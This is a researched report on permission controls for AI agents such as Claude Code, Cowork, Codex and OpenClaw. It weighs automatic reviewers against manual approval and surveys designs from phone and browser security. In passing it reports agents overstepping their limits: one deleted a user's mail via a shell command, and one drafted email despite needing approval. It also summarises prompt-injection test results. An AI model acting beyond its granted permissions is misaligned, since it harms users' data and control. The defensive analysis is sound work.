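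Auto mode began as a research preview on 24 March 2026 and became generally available on 10 July, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). On 14 August it became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans. Anthropic's staff had already adopted it, and told Willison that "almost every single person" in the company used it.

By late November, recent versions of Claude Code started interactive sessions in auto mode on every plan and through every cloud provider. The main exceptions were organisations that had turned it off or used Anthropic's configuration for US health-privacy law, older models that don't support it, and people who had chosen another mode. Those people keep their chosen mode, but Claude Code asks the ones on individual and Team plans once whether they want to switch.

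The new default therefore mostly moved people who had been getting approval prompts. Those who had made bypass mode their default stay in it unless they accept the offer to switch, though they have the most to gain from a reviewer. In March, Anthropic called auto mode a substantial improvement on bypass mode.

On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans. The change brings automatic review to people who have never opened a terminal. Claude Cowork, for example, can sort folders, prepare spreadsheets and use someone's email or calendar through links called connectors. In late November, Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Cowork* still described the change as rolling out on individual and Team plans. Manual approval remained the default on Enterprise plans, except in the side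 panel of the Chrome browser.

Each connector tool also has its own permission, and what that permission does depends on the mode.

| Permission for the tool | Manual mode | Auto mode | Skip mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always allow | It runs | It runs, usually with no automatic check | It runs |
| Needs approval | The user gets a prompt | It runs unless the automatic check flags it | It runs |
| Always ask | The user gets a prompt | The user gets a prompt | The user gets a prompt |
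| Blocked | Claude can't use it | Claude can't use it | Claude can't use it |

Someone who set email to "Needs approval" could easily assume that they would see each message before it was sent, but in Auto mode they may not. Clicking "Always allow" for the same tool removes the automatic check as well, unless the connector marks the tool as destructive. Claude Code, by contrast, ignores the broadest allow rules in auto mode.

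"Always ask", which Anthropic is still introducing, lets the user decide again when Claude may use a particular tool. The user's answer replaces the automatic check, so that check can no longer catch a careless click. Claude may also be able to get the same information through another tool without asking.

Some limits stay the same in every mode. Cowork asks before permanently deleting files, and Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* rules out purchases and permanent deletions. In its guide to Cowork, Anthropic advises people to stay close and review what Claude does when the work involves money, messages or important files, but it also invites them to "step away, and come back to finished work".

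### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic's main evidence from real use is its study of flagged Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026. The sessions came from accounts that had agreed to share their data, and a model graded each one on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting live database records, occurred in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions. The rate was also higher in manual sessions at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

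Auto mode was still optional in these months, so users chose which group they were in. Programmers who turned it on may have been more skilled, or may have used it only for projects where little could go wrong. Those who expected trouble may have kept manual approval so they could watch. Any of these differences could produce the gap even if the reviewer had no effect.

The figures are also shares of flagged sessions, and Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions it flagged in each mode. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, with 1,000 flagged in manual mode and 3,000 in auto mode. Then 63 manual sessions and 72 auto sessions would have contained serious harm, so auto mode would have the worse record. Auto mode could have more flagged sessions if the safety systems flagged a session even when the reviewer had blocked the attempt.

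It is also unclear whether the grading model treated clicking "approve" as asking for the action. If it didn't, the harm counted in manual sessions includes some that users had seen and accepted.

A likely bias in the other direction is that Claude can work for longer without stopping in auto mode, so each session gives it more chances to do damage. The reviewer's record may therefore be better than 2.4% suggests. The gap is large enough to take seriously, but its size is weak evidence of how much harm would disappear if everyone switched. Anthropic could find out by giving auto mode to a random half of new users. The gradual release to Claude's other apps would have been a good opportunity, but Anthropic has published no such comparison.

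Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test how well the same models resist planted instructions with and without an automatic reviewer, using 72 attack scenarios run ten times each. No attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, which uses the reviewer, but only 0.09% succeeded on average in bypass mode, so the reviewer had almost no attacks left to stop. Against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, 19.03% of attacks succeeded with full access and 5.83% with automatic review, a reduction of more than two-thirds. The reviewer may not account for all of that reduction, because Codex's review mode also adds a sandbox. OpenAI released a newer reviewer shortly before Anthropic published the results.

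### Predicting what one person would allow

A reviewer could also learn what its own user tends to allow. Wu and colleagues built a predictor of such choices from people's answers about sharing data with an imagined assistant. It combines a person's past choices with those of people who answered similarly, and a language model makes the final prediction. Its predictions matched people's answers 85.1% of the time.

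That figure covers only choices of "always share" or "never share". The researchers left out the answers in which people wanted the assistant to ask again, which were more than half of the total. About 69% of the remaining answers were "always", so a program that shared everything would have been right 69% of the time. Without any of a person's earlier choices, the predictor was right only 66.9% of the time, although it avoided most of the wrongful sharing. Adding the person's choices from one to four requests raised its accuracy to 77.7%.

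Groschupp, Lain and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?*, tried a simpler method. They asked 307 smartphone users to describe their attitude to sharing personal information, which took about eight minutes. Participants then made 14,682 decisions about whether apps should get access to things like their location or contacts. A language model made the same decisions, first without each person's description and then with it.

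Without descriptions, the best of six models agreed with the majority of participants on 86% of the requests. Agreement with individuals was much lower. GPT-4o matched 66.5% of people's decisions without their descriptions and 70.4% with them. Newer models have since surpassed GPT-4o and may interpret such descriptions better.

The table gives both systems' errors as shares of all decisions so that they can be compared. The figures for Wu and colleagues' predictor are calculated from the rates they report.

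| Outcome | Wu and colleagues' predictor | GPT-4o with the person's description |
|---|---|---|
| Matched the person's choice | 85.1% | 70.4% |
| Allowed something the person refused | 4.7% | 10.4% |
| Refused something the person allowed | 10.3% | 19.2% |

The percentages in the two columns come from different kinds of choices, so they don't show which method is better. In both, wrongful refusals were about twice as common as wrongful permissions. A wrongful refusal usually makes the agent stall or ask, while a wrongful permission can send someone's passport number to a stranger, which the owner can't undo.

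Refusals can still make an agent useless for some jobs. Wu and colleagues' predictor refused to share payment details in 87.5% of the cases where people would have allowed it. An agent that relied on it could find a flight but could rarely pay for it.

Both systems can reduce errors by leaving uncertain cases to the user. When Wu and colleagues acted only on confident predictions, accuracy rose to 94.4%, but the predictor covered only about a quarter of requests. Groschupp and colleagues tested one setting in which GPT-4o could allow a request only when it was completely confident. It decided 64% of requests and never allowed one that the participant had refused, but 30% of its decisions were refusals of requests the participant had allowed. Out of 100 requests, the user would decide 36, and GPT-4o would refuse about 19 that the user would have allowed.

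Wu and colleagues' system was least accurate for people with unusual or changeable preferences. Accuracy was 97.6% for the most predictable fifth of users and 69.7% for the least predictable fifth. It was 49% for one person, who mostly shared data about travel, health and their smart home but mostly refused to share data about finance, shopping and social matters. The predictor seems to have applied this person's habits in one group of topics to the other. It also tended to follow suggestions based on similar users even when those suggestions were wrong, and they were wrong more often for the people it already predicted badly.

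GPT-4o followed strong views more easily than mixed ones. If someone wrote that they grant every permission and then did so, their description gave the model a rule that worked. At the extremes, the descriptions raised agreement by 55 percentage points for one person and lowered it by 33 for another. Among the ten people whose agreement fell the most, some had described themselves as cautious and then allowed nearly everything, or the reverse. A better model can't fully solve this, because nothing indicates whether it should follow the description or the behaviour.

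People don't always stand by their first answer. When Groschupp and colleagues showed participants a model's decisions that differed from their own, along with its reasons, participants preferred the model's choice 49% of the time. They agreed more often when the model had refused something they had allowed (60%) than when it had allowed something they had refused (27%). The researchers say they can't tell whether participants noticed a risk they had missed or were simply persuaded by the explanation.

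### Effort, transparency and control

No single set of rules suits everyone. Michael and Roesner, at the University of Washington, give the example of an agent that may send passport details only to recognised airlines. That rule is too strict for someone who books through a specialist travel service and too loose for someone who never wants the details shared. They surveyed 21 proposed systems that let each user have their own permissions. The table is a simplified guide to the trade-offs.

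| What decides | Effort for the user | What the user can see | What the user can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user, at each prompt | High throughout | Each request before it runs | Each decision |
| Exact rules that ordinary code enforces | High at first, then low | The rule and what it covers | The rule, if the system allows editing |
| Rules in everyday language that a model applies | Low | The rule, but not how the model will read it | The wording |
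| Predictions from context or past choices | Very low | Often only the result | Often nothing directly |
| A general automatic reviewer | Very low | Often only what it blocked | Whether to use it, and sometimes a few exceptions |

Twelve of the 21 systems were designed to take little effort, eleven expressed permissions in a precise formal language, and twelve enforced them without leaving the decision to a model, but none did all three. Only six clearly let people change or withdraw a permission later, and two of those allowed it only between sessions. Without that option, a person who starts using a new bank or stops trusting an app couldn't change what they had already decided.

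Michael and Roesner found that the five commercial agents they tried were better at letting people change permissions but otherwise tended either to prompt constantly or to let a model decide with little explanation. The Claude chatbot created an email draft without asking even though it was set to "Needs approval", and a technical log marked the action as needing no approval. Codex had a clear switch for automatic review, but it applied to every tool in the session. The researchers found no way to set permissions in ChatGPT's agent mode, which works through a remote browser.

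Since those tests, Anthropic has documented what "Needs approval" means in each mode and begun to offer "Always ask". These changes address much of the researchers' complaint about the email draft. Their other concern has become more pressing now that automatic review is the default, because many more people depend on decisions they don't see.

### Comparing the reviewer with the person

If an automatic reviewer misses 17% of plainly dangerous actions, it protects better than a user who would catch fewer than 83% of them. Anthropic's testers caught far fewer, and a rough estimate based on browser warnings is that people protecting their own files might catch half. Someone who reads every command could do better than the reviewer, but the evidence on repeated prompts suggests that few people keep this up. The 17% figure comes from programmers' work at Anthropic, and no comparable figure exists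 for an agent that handles family email and shopping.

Users refuse many actions for reasons other than danger. Most of the students who used OpenClaw wanted to see an email before it went out, even though they thought it was adequate. A general reviewer would probably have allowed the email, since a user had asked for it and it did no obvious harm. Claude Code users can add "ask" and deny rules that still apply in auto mode, but they have to think of them in advance. UpGuard's sample suggests that few people write deny rules.

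People may also stop watching once they know that a model is checking. Suppose a watching user would notice half of the dangerous actions the reviewer misses. Together they would miss 8.5% of dangerous actions, while the reviewer alone would miss 17%. That is still better than the 50% missed by a user who catches half of them alone. Nobody has published figures on whether people interrupt their agents less after switching to automatic review.

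Another drawback of relying on one reviewer is that a trick that gets past Claude's reviewer could work on everyone who uses it, whereas careless people miss different things. Michael and Roesner note that reviewers of this kind are vulnerable to attackers who adapt to them.

"Auto" would add a check for an OpenClaw owner who has always used "full" mode, which has no approval step. It would also prompt that owner to decide on every command the reviewer found unclear, and the owner would face the usual temptation to approve those prompts without reading them.

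## Which designs have moved users toward safer settings

An automatic reviewer requires little effort from the user, but it applies much the same rules to everyone. Better prompts and settings might help people choose limits that suit them. These designs should be judged by whether they change people's behavior, because feeling in control is a poor sign of being protected. In Yan's experiment with an imaginary assistant, the people who wrote standing rules stopped the fewest unwanted actions but reported about as much control as everyone else.

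The table ranks the main designs by the strength of the best evidence that each one changes behaviour. The strongest evidence comes from phones and browsers, where researchers could change something for ordinary users and record how those users responded.

| Best evidence | Designs |
|---|---|
| Large field experiment | Redesigned browser warnings, quieter notification requests, limits on how long a browser remembers an exception |
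| Small field study on people's own phones | Messages about how often apps take data, personal recommendations for app permissions |
| Laboratory or online experiment | Prompts that force attention, fuller prompts from agents, narrower "always allow" choices for agents |
| Surveys and interviews | Permission by the act itself, previews before an agent sends email |
| Apparently none | Setup questions about an agent's purpose, agent permissions that expire, OpenClaw's security audit, packaged sandboxes |

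### Making the safer choice easier

Most Chrome users once clicked through certificate warnings. Google rewrote the warning without technical terms, made the "Back to safety" button stand out and moved the link for continuing behind an "Advanced" button. According to SecurityWeek, the share of people who turned back rose from 31% to 58% in a controlled field experiment, and from 37% to 62% after the general release.

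Slides by Felt, one of the Google researchers, give results for three versions, each with a sample of more than 4,000. Users heeded the old warning 30.9% of the time and the final one 58.3% of the time. For an intermediate version, which seems to have had the new wording without the visual steering, the figure was only 32.1%. People understood the final warning little better than the old one, so the gain came almost entirely from making the safe choice easier than the other.

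A similar design might therefore help agent owners who never learn what a shell command does. But many certificate warnings are false alarms, so some of the people who turned back gave up on a safe site. Turning back is also easy in a browser, whereas someone who refuses an agent's command still has an unfinished job, so an agent's prompt needs a safe alternative to steer people towards. When an agent asks to delete 300 files, the prompt could make "Move to a holding folder" the prominent button and put permanent deletion one step further away. No published experiment appears to have tried this with an agent.

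Since February 2020, Chrome has also shown a less intrusive notification request to people who usually refuse such requests and on sites where most people refuse them. Igor Bilogrevic and colleagues at Google compared this design with the usual one, using data from more than 40 million users. The less intrusive version cut unnecessary actions on the prompts by up to 30% but changed few permissions, since the rate at which people granted notifications fell by less than 5%. An agent could treat unimportant requests the same way, but only if it can continue the rest of the job while it waits.

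### Telling people what their apps have taken

*Your Location has been Shared 5,398 Times!* (Almuhimedi, Schaub and colleagues, 2015) reports a 22-day study of 23 people using their own Android phones. During the first week, the researchers only recorded what the apps did. Then they gave everyone AppOps, a permission manager that Android normally kept hidden. In the last eight days, the phones also showed one message a day stating how many times apps had accessed the person's location, contacts, calendar or call logs. It named three of the apps and had a button that opened AppOps.

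| | AppOps alone (7 days) | AppOps and daily messages (8 days) |
|---|---|---|
| Times people opened AppOps | 51 | 69 |
| People who restricted something | 15 of 23 | 16 of 23 |
| Permissions restricted | 272 | 122 |

People had already dealt with many of the permissions they disliked, so the fall from 272 to 122 restrictions doesn't mean the messages failed. Interest in AppOps was also fading, with 39% of participants opening it on the third day but only 4% on the last day before the messages began. The messages revived that interest. Five people who had restricted nothing in their first week with AppOps now restricted something, and people made 95 of the 122 new restrictions within ten minutes of choosing to change their settings from a message.

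The number of accesses seems to have startled people. One participant reacted with "4182 [times] are you kidding me?" and removed the weather app responsible. Once people had AppOps open, they also reviewed other permissions, and two-thirds of the restrictions they made in response to a message concerned a kind of data the message hadn't mentioned.

The effect faded quickly. Of 41 people, 23 opened AppOps from the first message about a kind of data, but only 11 did so from a second message about the same kind four days later. The study also had no group that kept AppOps without the messages, so some of the later restrictions might have happened anyway. Still, only three people loosened any settings during the final phase, because an app had stopped working properly.

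A personal agent could send a similar message in the chat where its owner gives it instructions. It might report that it opened 212 files last week, 190 of them outside the folder the owner had mentioned. The gateway should write the message from its own records, since a model might describe its own activity wrongly. Nobody seems to have measured how owners respond to such messages. The phone results suggest that the first message would matter most and that later ones should appear only when something has changed.

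### Recommending settings to each person

People differ too much for one set of defaults to suit everyone, but few want to configure everything themselves. *A Personalized Privacy Assistant for Mobile App Permissions*, a poster by a group at Carnegie Mellon University, describes an assistant the group built to deal with this. The assistant asks the user a few questions, matches the answers to a profile of like-minded people and recommends settings for the apps on the phone. It makes new recommendations when the user installs more apps.

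*Follow My Recommendations* (Liu, Andersen and colleagues, 2016) tested an assistant that recommended app permission settings to 72 people on their own phones. Users accepted 78.7% of the recommendations. Daily messages then encouraged them to review their settings, and although they engaged with the messages, they changed only 5.1% of the settings they had accepted.

Accepting a recommendation takes less effort than rejecting it, so the 78.7% acceptance rate partly reflects people's tendency to accept any suggested setting. The 5.1% figure is better evidence that the assistant chose well, since the messages gave people repeated chances to notice a bad setting. An earlier draft, *To Deny, or Not to Deny*, describes collecting preferences from 84 people to build the recommendations and testing the recommendations on 51 others. People who used the assistant ended up with more restrictive settings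 than a control group. These results don't show how people would feel about their settings months later, or whether the restrictions prevented any harm.

An agent's setup program would do the same if it asked the owner what the agent is for and then proposed permissions, instead of offering a choice of tool profiles. *AC4A* (2026) describes a system close to this. A user can ask in everyday words to let the agent see one month of a calendar, and a language model turns the request into a formal permission, which the user reviews before it takes effect. The system can also infer from a task request what access the task needs. Wu and colleagues' predictor of sharing choices resembles the phone assistant too, but they tested it on answers about imagined situations. No experiment appears to have tested whether people end up with different settings after answering questions about purpose than after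 using an ordinary settings page.

### Prompts that force attention

Cristian Bravo-Lillo and colleagues designed dialog boxes to draw attention to the most important text. Some only highlighted the text, while others stopped people from continuing for a moment or until they had interacted with it. In two online experiments published in 2013, people decided whether to install what looked like a browser plugin from another site. Those who saw the dialogs that temporarily blocked them were less likely to ignore signs that the plugin might be harmful.

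The same researchers ran a single-sitting experiment in which only 14% of people immediately noticed that the text of a repeated dialog had changed. The obstructive versions made people two to three times as likely to respond to the new text, but even triple 14% is only 42%, so most people would still miss it.

There is stronger evidence for warnings that keep changing their appearance. Vance and colleagues found that people refused risky apps less often as three weeks went on, but that this decline was slower when the warnings kept changing.

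An agent could make its owner tap the recipient's address before it sends an email. This would take a second or two and draw attention to the most likely serious mistake, a wrong address. Requiring a similar tap for every command would infuriate people and probably lead them to turn prompts off. Nobody appears to have tested such a prompt on people supervising an agent.

### Permissions that run out

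People who give an agent access for one job rarely remember to revoke it. Phones can revoke access automatically in two ways. Since 2020, Android users have been able to let an app use the camera, microphone or location "only this time", and iPhones have a similar option for location. Android also withdraws sensitive permissions from apps that the owner hasn't opened for a few months.

Automatic removal revokes an app's permission even if the owner isn't paying attention, and an owner who still needs the app can grant the permission again. One-time permission makes the app ask again next time, and every extra prompt makes people a little less careful. No published trial seems to compare people who have either feature with people who don't.

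The best evidence on expiry comes from browsers. Google ran a field experiment over several months, with about 1.6 million certificate warnings, to decide how long Chrome should remember a user's choice to ignore a warning and visit the site. The length of time substantially affected how often people heeded the warnings, and Google settled on a week. That limits how long a mistake lasts without asking people about the same site every day.

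Agents handle the expiry of permissions unevenly. In tests in May and June 2026, Michael and Roesner found that a new Claude Cowork session didn't inherit folder permissions from an earlier one. A reopened session still had its old permissions, however, and the researchers found no way to withdraw them within the app. IMDA's *Responsible Deployment of OpenClaw* (2026) recommends time limits for agents that run unsupervised with high privileges, but does not test them.

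Android's rule would need adjusting for OpenClaw, because the agent wakes every half hour by default and so never counts as unused. Each permission would need its own timer, so that calendar access would lapse after three months without use, even if the agent had been reading mail the whole time.

### Permission by the act itself

*User-Driven Access Control*, a 2012 paper by Roesner, Kohno and colleagues, proposed that computers should avoid asking a separate permission question wherever they can. For example, when a photo editor needs a picture, it displays a "Choose" button that belongs to the operating system. Pressing the button opens a list of files that the editor can't see, and the system gives the editor only the file the user picks. Picking the file grants the permission, so the user has nothing further to approve and no standing access to forget about.

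The same idea works for a camera button that permits one photograph. The system must ensure that the press is genuine. An app can't alter or cover the button, and the system activates it only after it has been fully visible in one place for a fifth of a second, which stops an app from moving it under a finger just before a tap. An app could still trick people into pressing these buttons, for example by building them into a game of noughts and crosses.

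Roesner and colleagues examined 100 popular Android apps and found that 91 needed sensitive access only in direct response to something the user did, although Android granted permanent access to anything an app had listed. Their surveys suggest that people already expect access to depend on their actions. Of 139 respondents, more than 40% wrongly believed that an app could read copied text only when the user pasted it. In a second survey, most of the 186 respondents thought an app shouldn't be able to use the camera until they pressed the relevant button. These results show what apps need and what people expect, but not how much safer people's choices become under such a design, though a user who picks one photograph is unlikely to give an app access to the whole disk by doing so.

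In a version for agents, dragging a file into the chat would give the agent that file but not the folder it came from, and forwarding an email would give it that conversation. When the agent had written a message, the gateway would display it with a "Send" button that the model could not press. When the owner pressed it, the gateway would send exactly the version on the screen.

This suits jobs that start or finish with a user's action. It can't cover an agent that sorts mail overnight, when nobody is there to press anything. In Roesner and colleagues' sample, only 16% of accesses had to happen without a user's action. The share is probably much higher for a personal agent, and those accesses still need permission granted in advance.

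### Previews and narrower rules for agents

In interviews with students using OpenClaw, nearly all wanted to see an email before it went out, which supports previews. *Assistant or Actor?* proposes turning that preference into rules for each type of action, such as always asking before sending email, never asking before searching files, and asking once about changing files. It acknowledges that previewing every step may be impossible when later steps depend on earlier results.

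A better display doesn't always lead to better decisions. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies of how people check an agent's work. The final interface showed what the task required and what the agent had assumed. People using it found errors faster and felt more confident, but they weren't meaningfully more accurate. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, people approved far fewer forbidden actions when the prompt included the user's restriction and the likely outcome. The studies differ in many ways, but a preview seems most likely to help when it supplies a fact the person needs and wouldn't otherwise have, such as what an attachment contains. No experiment appears to have measured whether previews stop people from sending an agent's bad emails from their own accounts.

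*Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) provides the best test of narrower rules. Its system, ConLeash, replaces the usual choice between "allow once" and "always allow" with a few permissions of different breadth. If an agent wants to email a brochure, an ordinary "always allow" would cover every later email, to anyone, with any attachment. One of ConLeash's options might cover only emails to that recipient with files from the sales folder. If the user chooses that option and the agent later tries to attach a file from elsewhere, ConLeash prompts the user again.

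Sixteen people who used agents tried both ConLeash's prompt and an ordinary one. They chose some form of "always allow" in 46.3% of decisions with ConLeash, compared with 13.3% with the ordinary prompt. ConLeash could then let 41.9% of the agent's actions through without another prompt, because an earlier answer covered them. Fifteen of the sixteen preferred ConLeash.

"Allow once" is narrower than any permanent rule, so the people using ConLeash granted more lasting permission. Li and colleagues argue that they were still safer, because 13 of the 16 had said they normally use "always allow" just to dismiss prompts. That is plausible, but those same people chose "always allow" in only 13.3% of decisions in the ordinary condition, so they were evidently more careful in the study than at home. A longer trial on people's own accounts would show whether narrow rules replace broad ones or add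 to them. ConLeash can't yet handle a limit such as "allow for today".

The participants could also type rules in everyday language, such as a ban on sending a tax form to anyone. ConLeash correctly enforced 45 of the 48 rules they wrote. The rules it couldn't interpret were vague, like "don't touch my photos".

Rules for broad categories have a weaker record. In Yan's experiment, they protected people less than a prompt for every action did. They reduced the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9, but they didn't reliably save time over about eleven minutes when the time spent writing the rules was included. Only 10 of the 35 people chose "never" for private information. It would have been the better rule because the day's tasks required none of that information, but people couldn't have known that in advance.

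Yan suggests two remedies, both untested. If a user repeatedly approves messages to the same person, the system could propose a rule for that recipient alone. For actions that are easy to undo, it could start a short countdown and go ahead unless the user cancels.

### Security audits and packaged sandboxes

OpenClaw's security audit lists an installation's risky settings by severity. OpenClaw presents it as a way to check whether a setup has "drifted" from the defaults. If the audit checks only for drift, an owner could pass it while the agent runs every command without approval, because that is a default setting.

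There appears to be no study of how many owners run the audit or what they change afterwards. The nearest evidence is the small trial of a similar tool in *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users*, but the researchers had asked every participant to run it. The phone study suggests that people soon stop using a tool they must remember to open, so an audit that ran every week and reported only new problems would probably reach more owners than a command in a terminal.

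A packaged sandbox goes further by starting the agent within limits that someone else has configured. NVIDIA's NemoClaw runs OpenClaw in a sandbox that limits which files it can reach and which internet addresses it can contact. According to NVIDIA's *Which Open-Source Stack Adds Policy-Based Security Guardrails to an OpenClaw Assistant?* (2026), the installer offers three levels, "Restricted", "Balanced" and "Open", with "Balanced" as the default. When the agent tries to contact an address that isn't already allowed, NemoClaw stops it and asks the owner. An approval lasts only for that session. To make it permanent, the owner has to edit a policy file and run the setup again.

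NemoClaw combines a restrictive default with permissions that expire, and evidence from other software supports both ideas. However, no published study seems to show which settings its users choose, how often they approve new addresses, or how many move to "Open". Its list of approved addresses controls where the agent can connect, not what it does there. An agent with access to a mail service may be able to read, send and delete messages unless something else stops it.

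### Setting up an agent to handle mail

If a person wanted an agent to sort incoming mail and draft replies, a setup program built on these ideas would first ask what the agent is for. It would then ask which mailbox to use and whether the agent should send replies or only write them, and propose the settings below. The daily frequency is an assumption for someone who gets 40 messages.

| What the agent might do | Setting | Times a day | Prompts if it always asks | Prompts with this design |
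|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open a new message | Allowed | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| Label it or move it to a folder | Allowed | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| Look up an earlier message | Allowed | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Save a draft reply | Allowed | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Send a reply | Preview | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Delete a message | Off | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| **Total** | | **110** | **110** | **8** |

Access to forwarding rules, payments, web browsing, shell commands and files outside the mailbox would also be off. If a reply needed an attachment, the user would pick the file, and the agent would get access to only that file. Instead of deleting messages, the agent would move them to a folder for the user to empty.

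At 10 seconds each, 110 prompts would take about 18 minutes a day. Eight previews would take about four and a half minutes at 33 seconds each, the time people spent on Hossain and colleagues' fullest prompts. Previews save less time if the agent groups its requests. If it checked the mailbox six times a day and asked once to read and once to file each batch, always asking would produce 42 prompts. Most people would also want to read a reply before sending it anyway.

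This works only if the owner accepts the "Allowed" settings. Someone who chose "ask" for reading private information, as 23 of Yan's 35 rule-writers did, would get 50 prompts a day just from opening messages. The setup program should therefore recommend a complete set of answers and explain it in one sentence, such as "It can read and file your mail, but it can't send anything without your approval."

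The gateway or the mail provider has to enforce these limits, because a written instruction can disappear from a long conversation. Gmail's permissions for outside programs have long combined writing drafts with sending them, so the gateway would need a mail tool that can send only through the preview. Shell commands must also stay off, or the agent could start another mail program, much as Summer Yue's agent used `exec` to delete her messages.

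The agent still reads strangers' emails, and an instruction planted in one could make it copy a detail from one message into a reply to someone else. The preview is then the last defence, but people often miss private details in a well-written draft. The preview should therefore show the recipient's name prominently, flag anyone the owner has never written to, and mark any passage taken from another conversation. The agent could also file an important message where nobody sees it. A weekly list of the messages it moved would help the owner notice.

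### Whether finer controls drive people back to "allow all"

A common objection to adding settings is that each one gives people another reason to give up. According to *It's Automatic* (Spice, 2016), a typical phone involves well over a hundred permission decisions, more than anyone can be expected to manage. Narrow permissions can also interact in confusing ways. With *AC4A*, two permissions may cover the same part of a calendar, so removing one doesn't necessarily end the access, and the user has to keep track of the overlap.

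The objection applies much less to systems that propose a few sensible limits when they matter than to designs that make the owner invent every rule. The phone assistant asked a few questions to handle a large number of settings, and most people kept what it recommended. ConLeash's users had more choices than usual and still preferred them, probably because each choice described the action in front of them. But the study was short and had only sixteen users. Nobody seems to have followed agent owners for months to see how many abandon narrow permissions.

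Even a simple limit will not last if it blocks the job the owner installed the agent for, as OpenClaw's week with the messaging profile suggested. Coarse controls can also push people towards "allow all". NemoClaw lists Outlook only at the "Open" level, which also lets the agent reach Slack, Discord and Jira. A person who wants help only with Outlook mail can approve the connection again in every session, edit a policy file or choose "Open". Choosing "Open" is easiest, but it grants three connections the person never wanted, because there is no simple way to allow Outlook alone.
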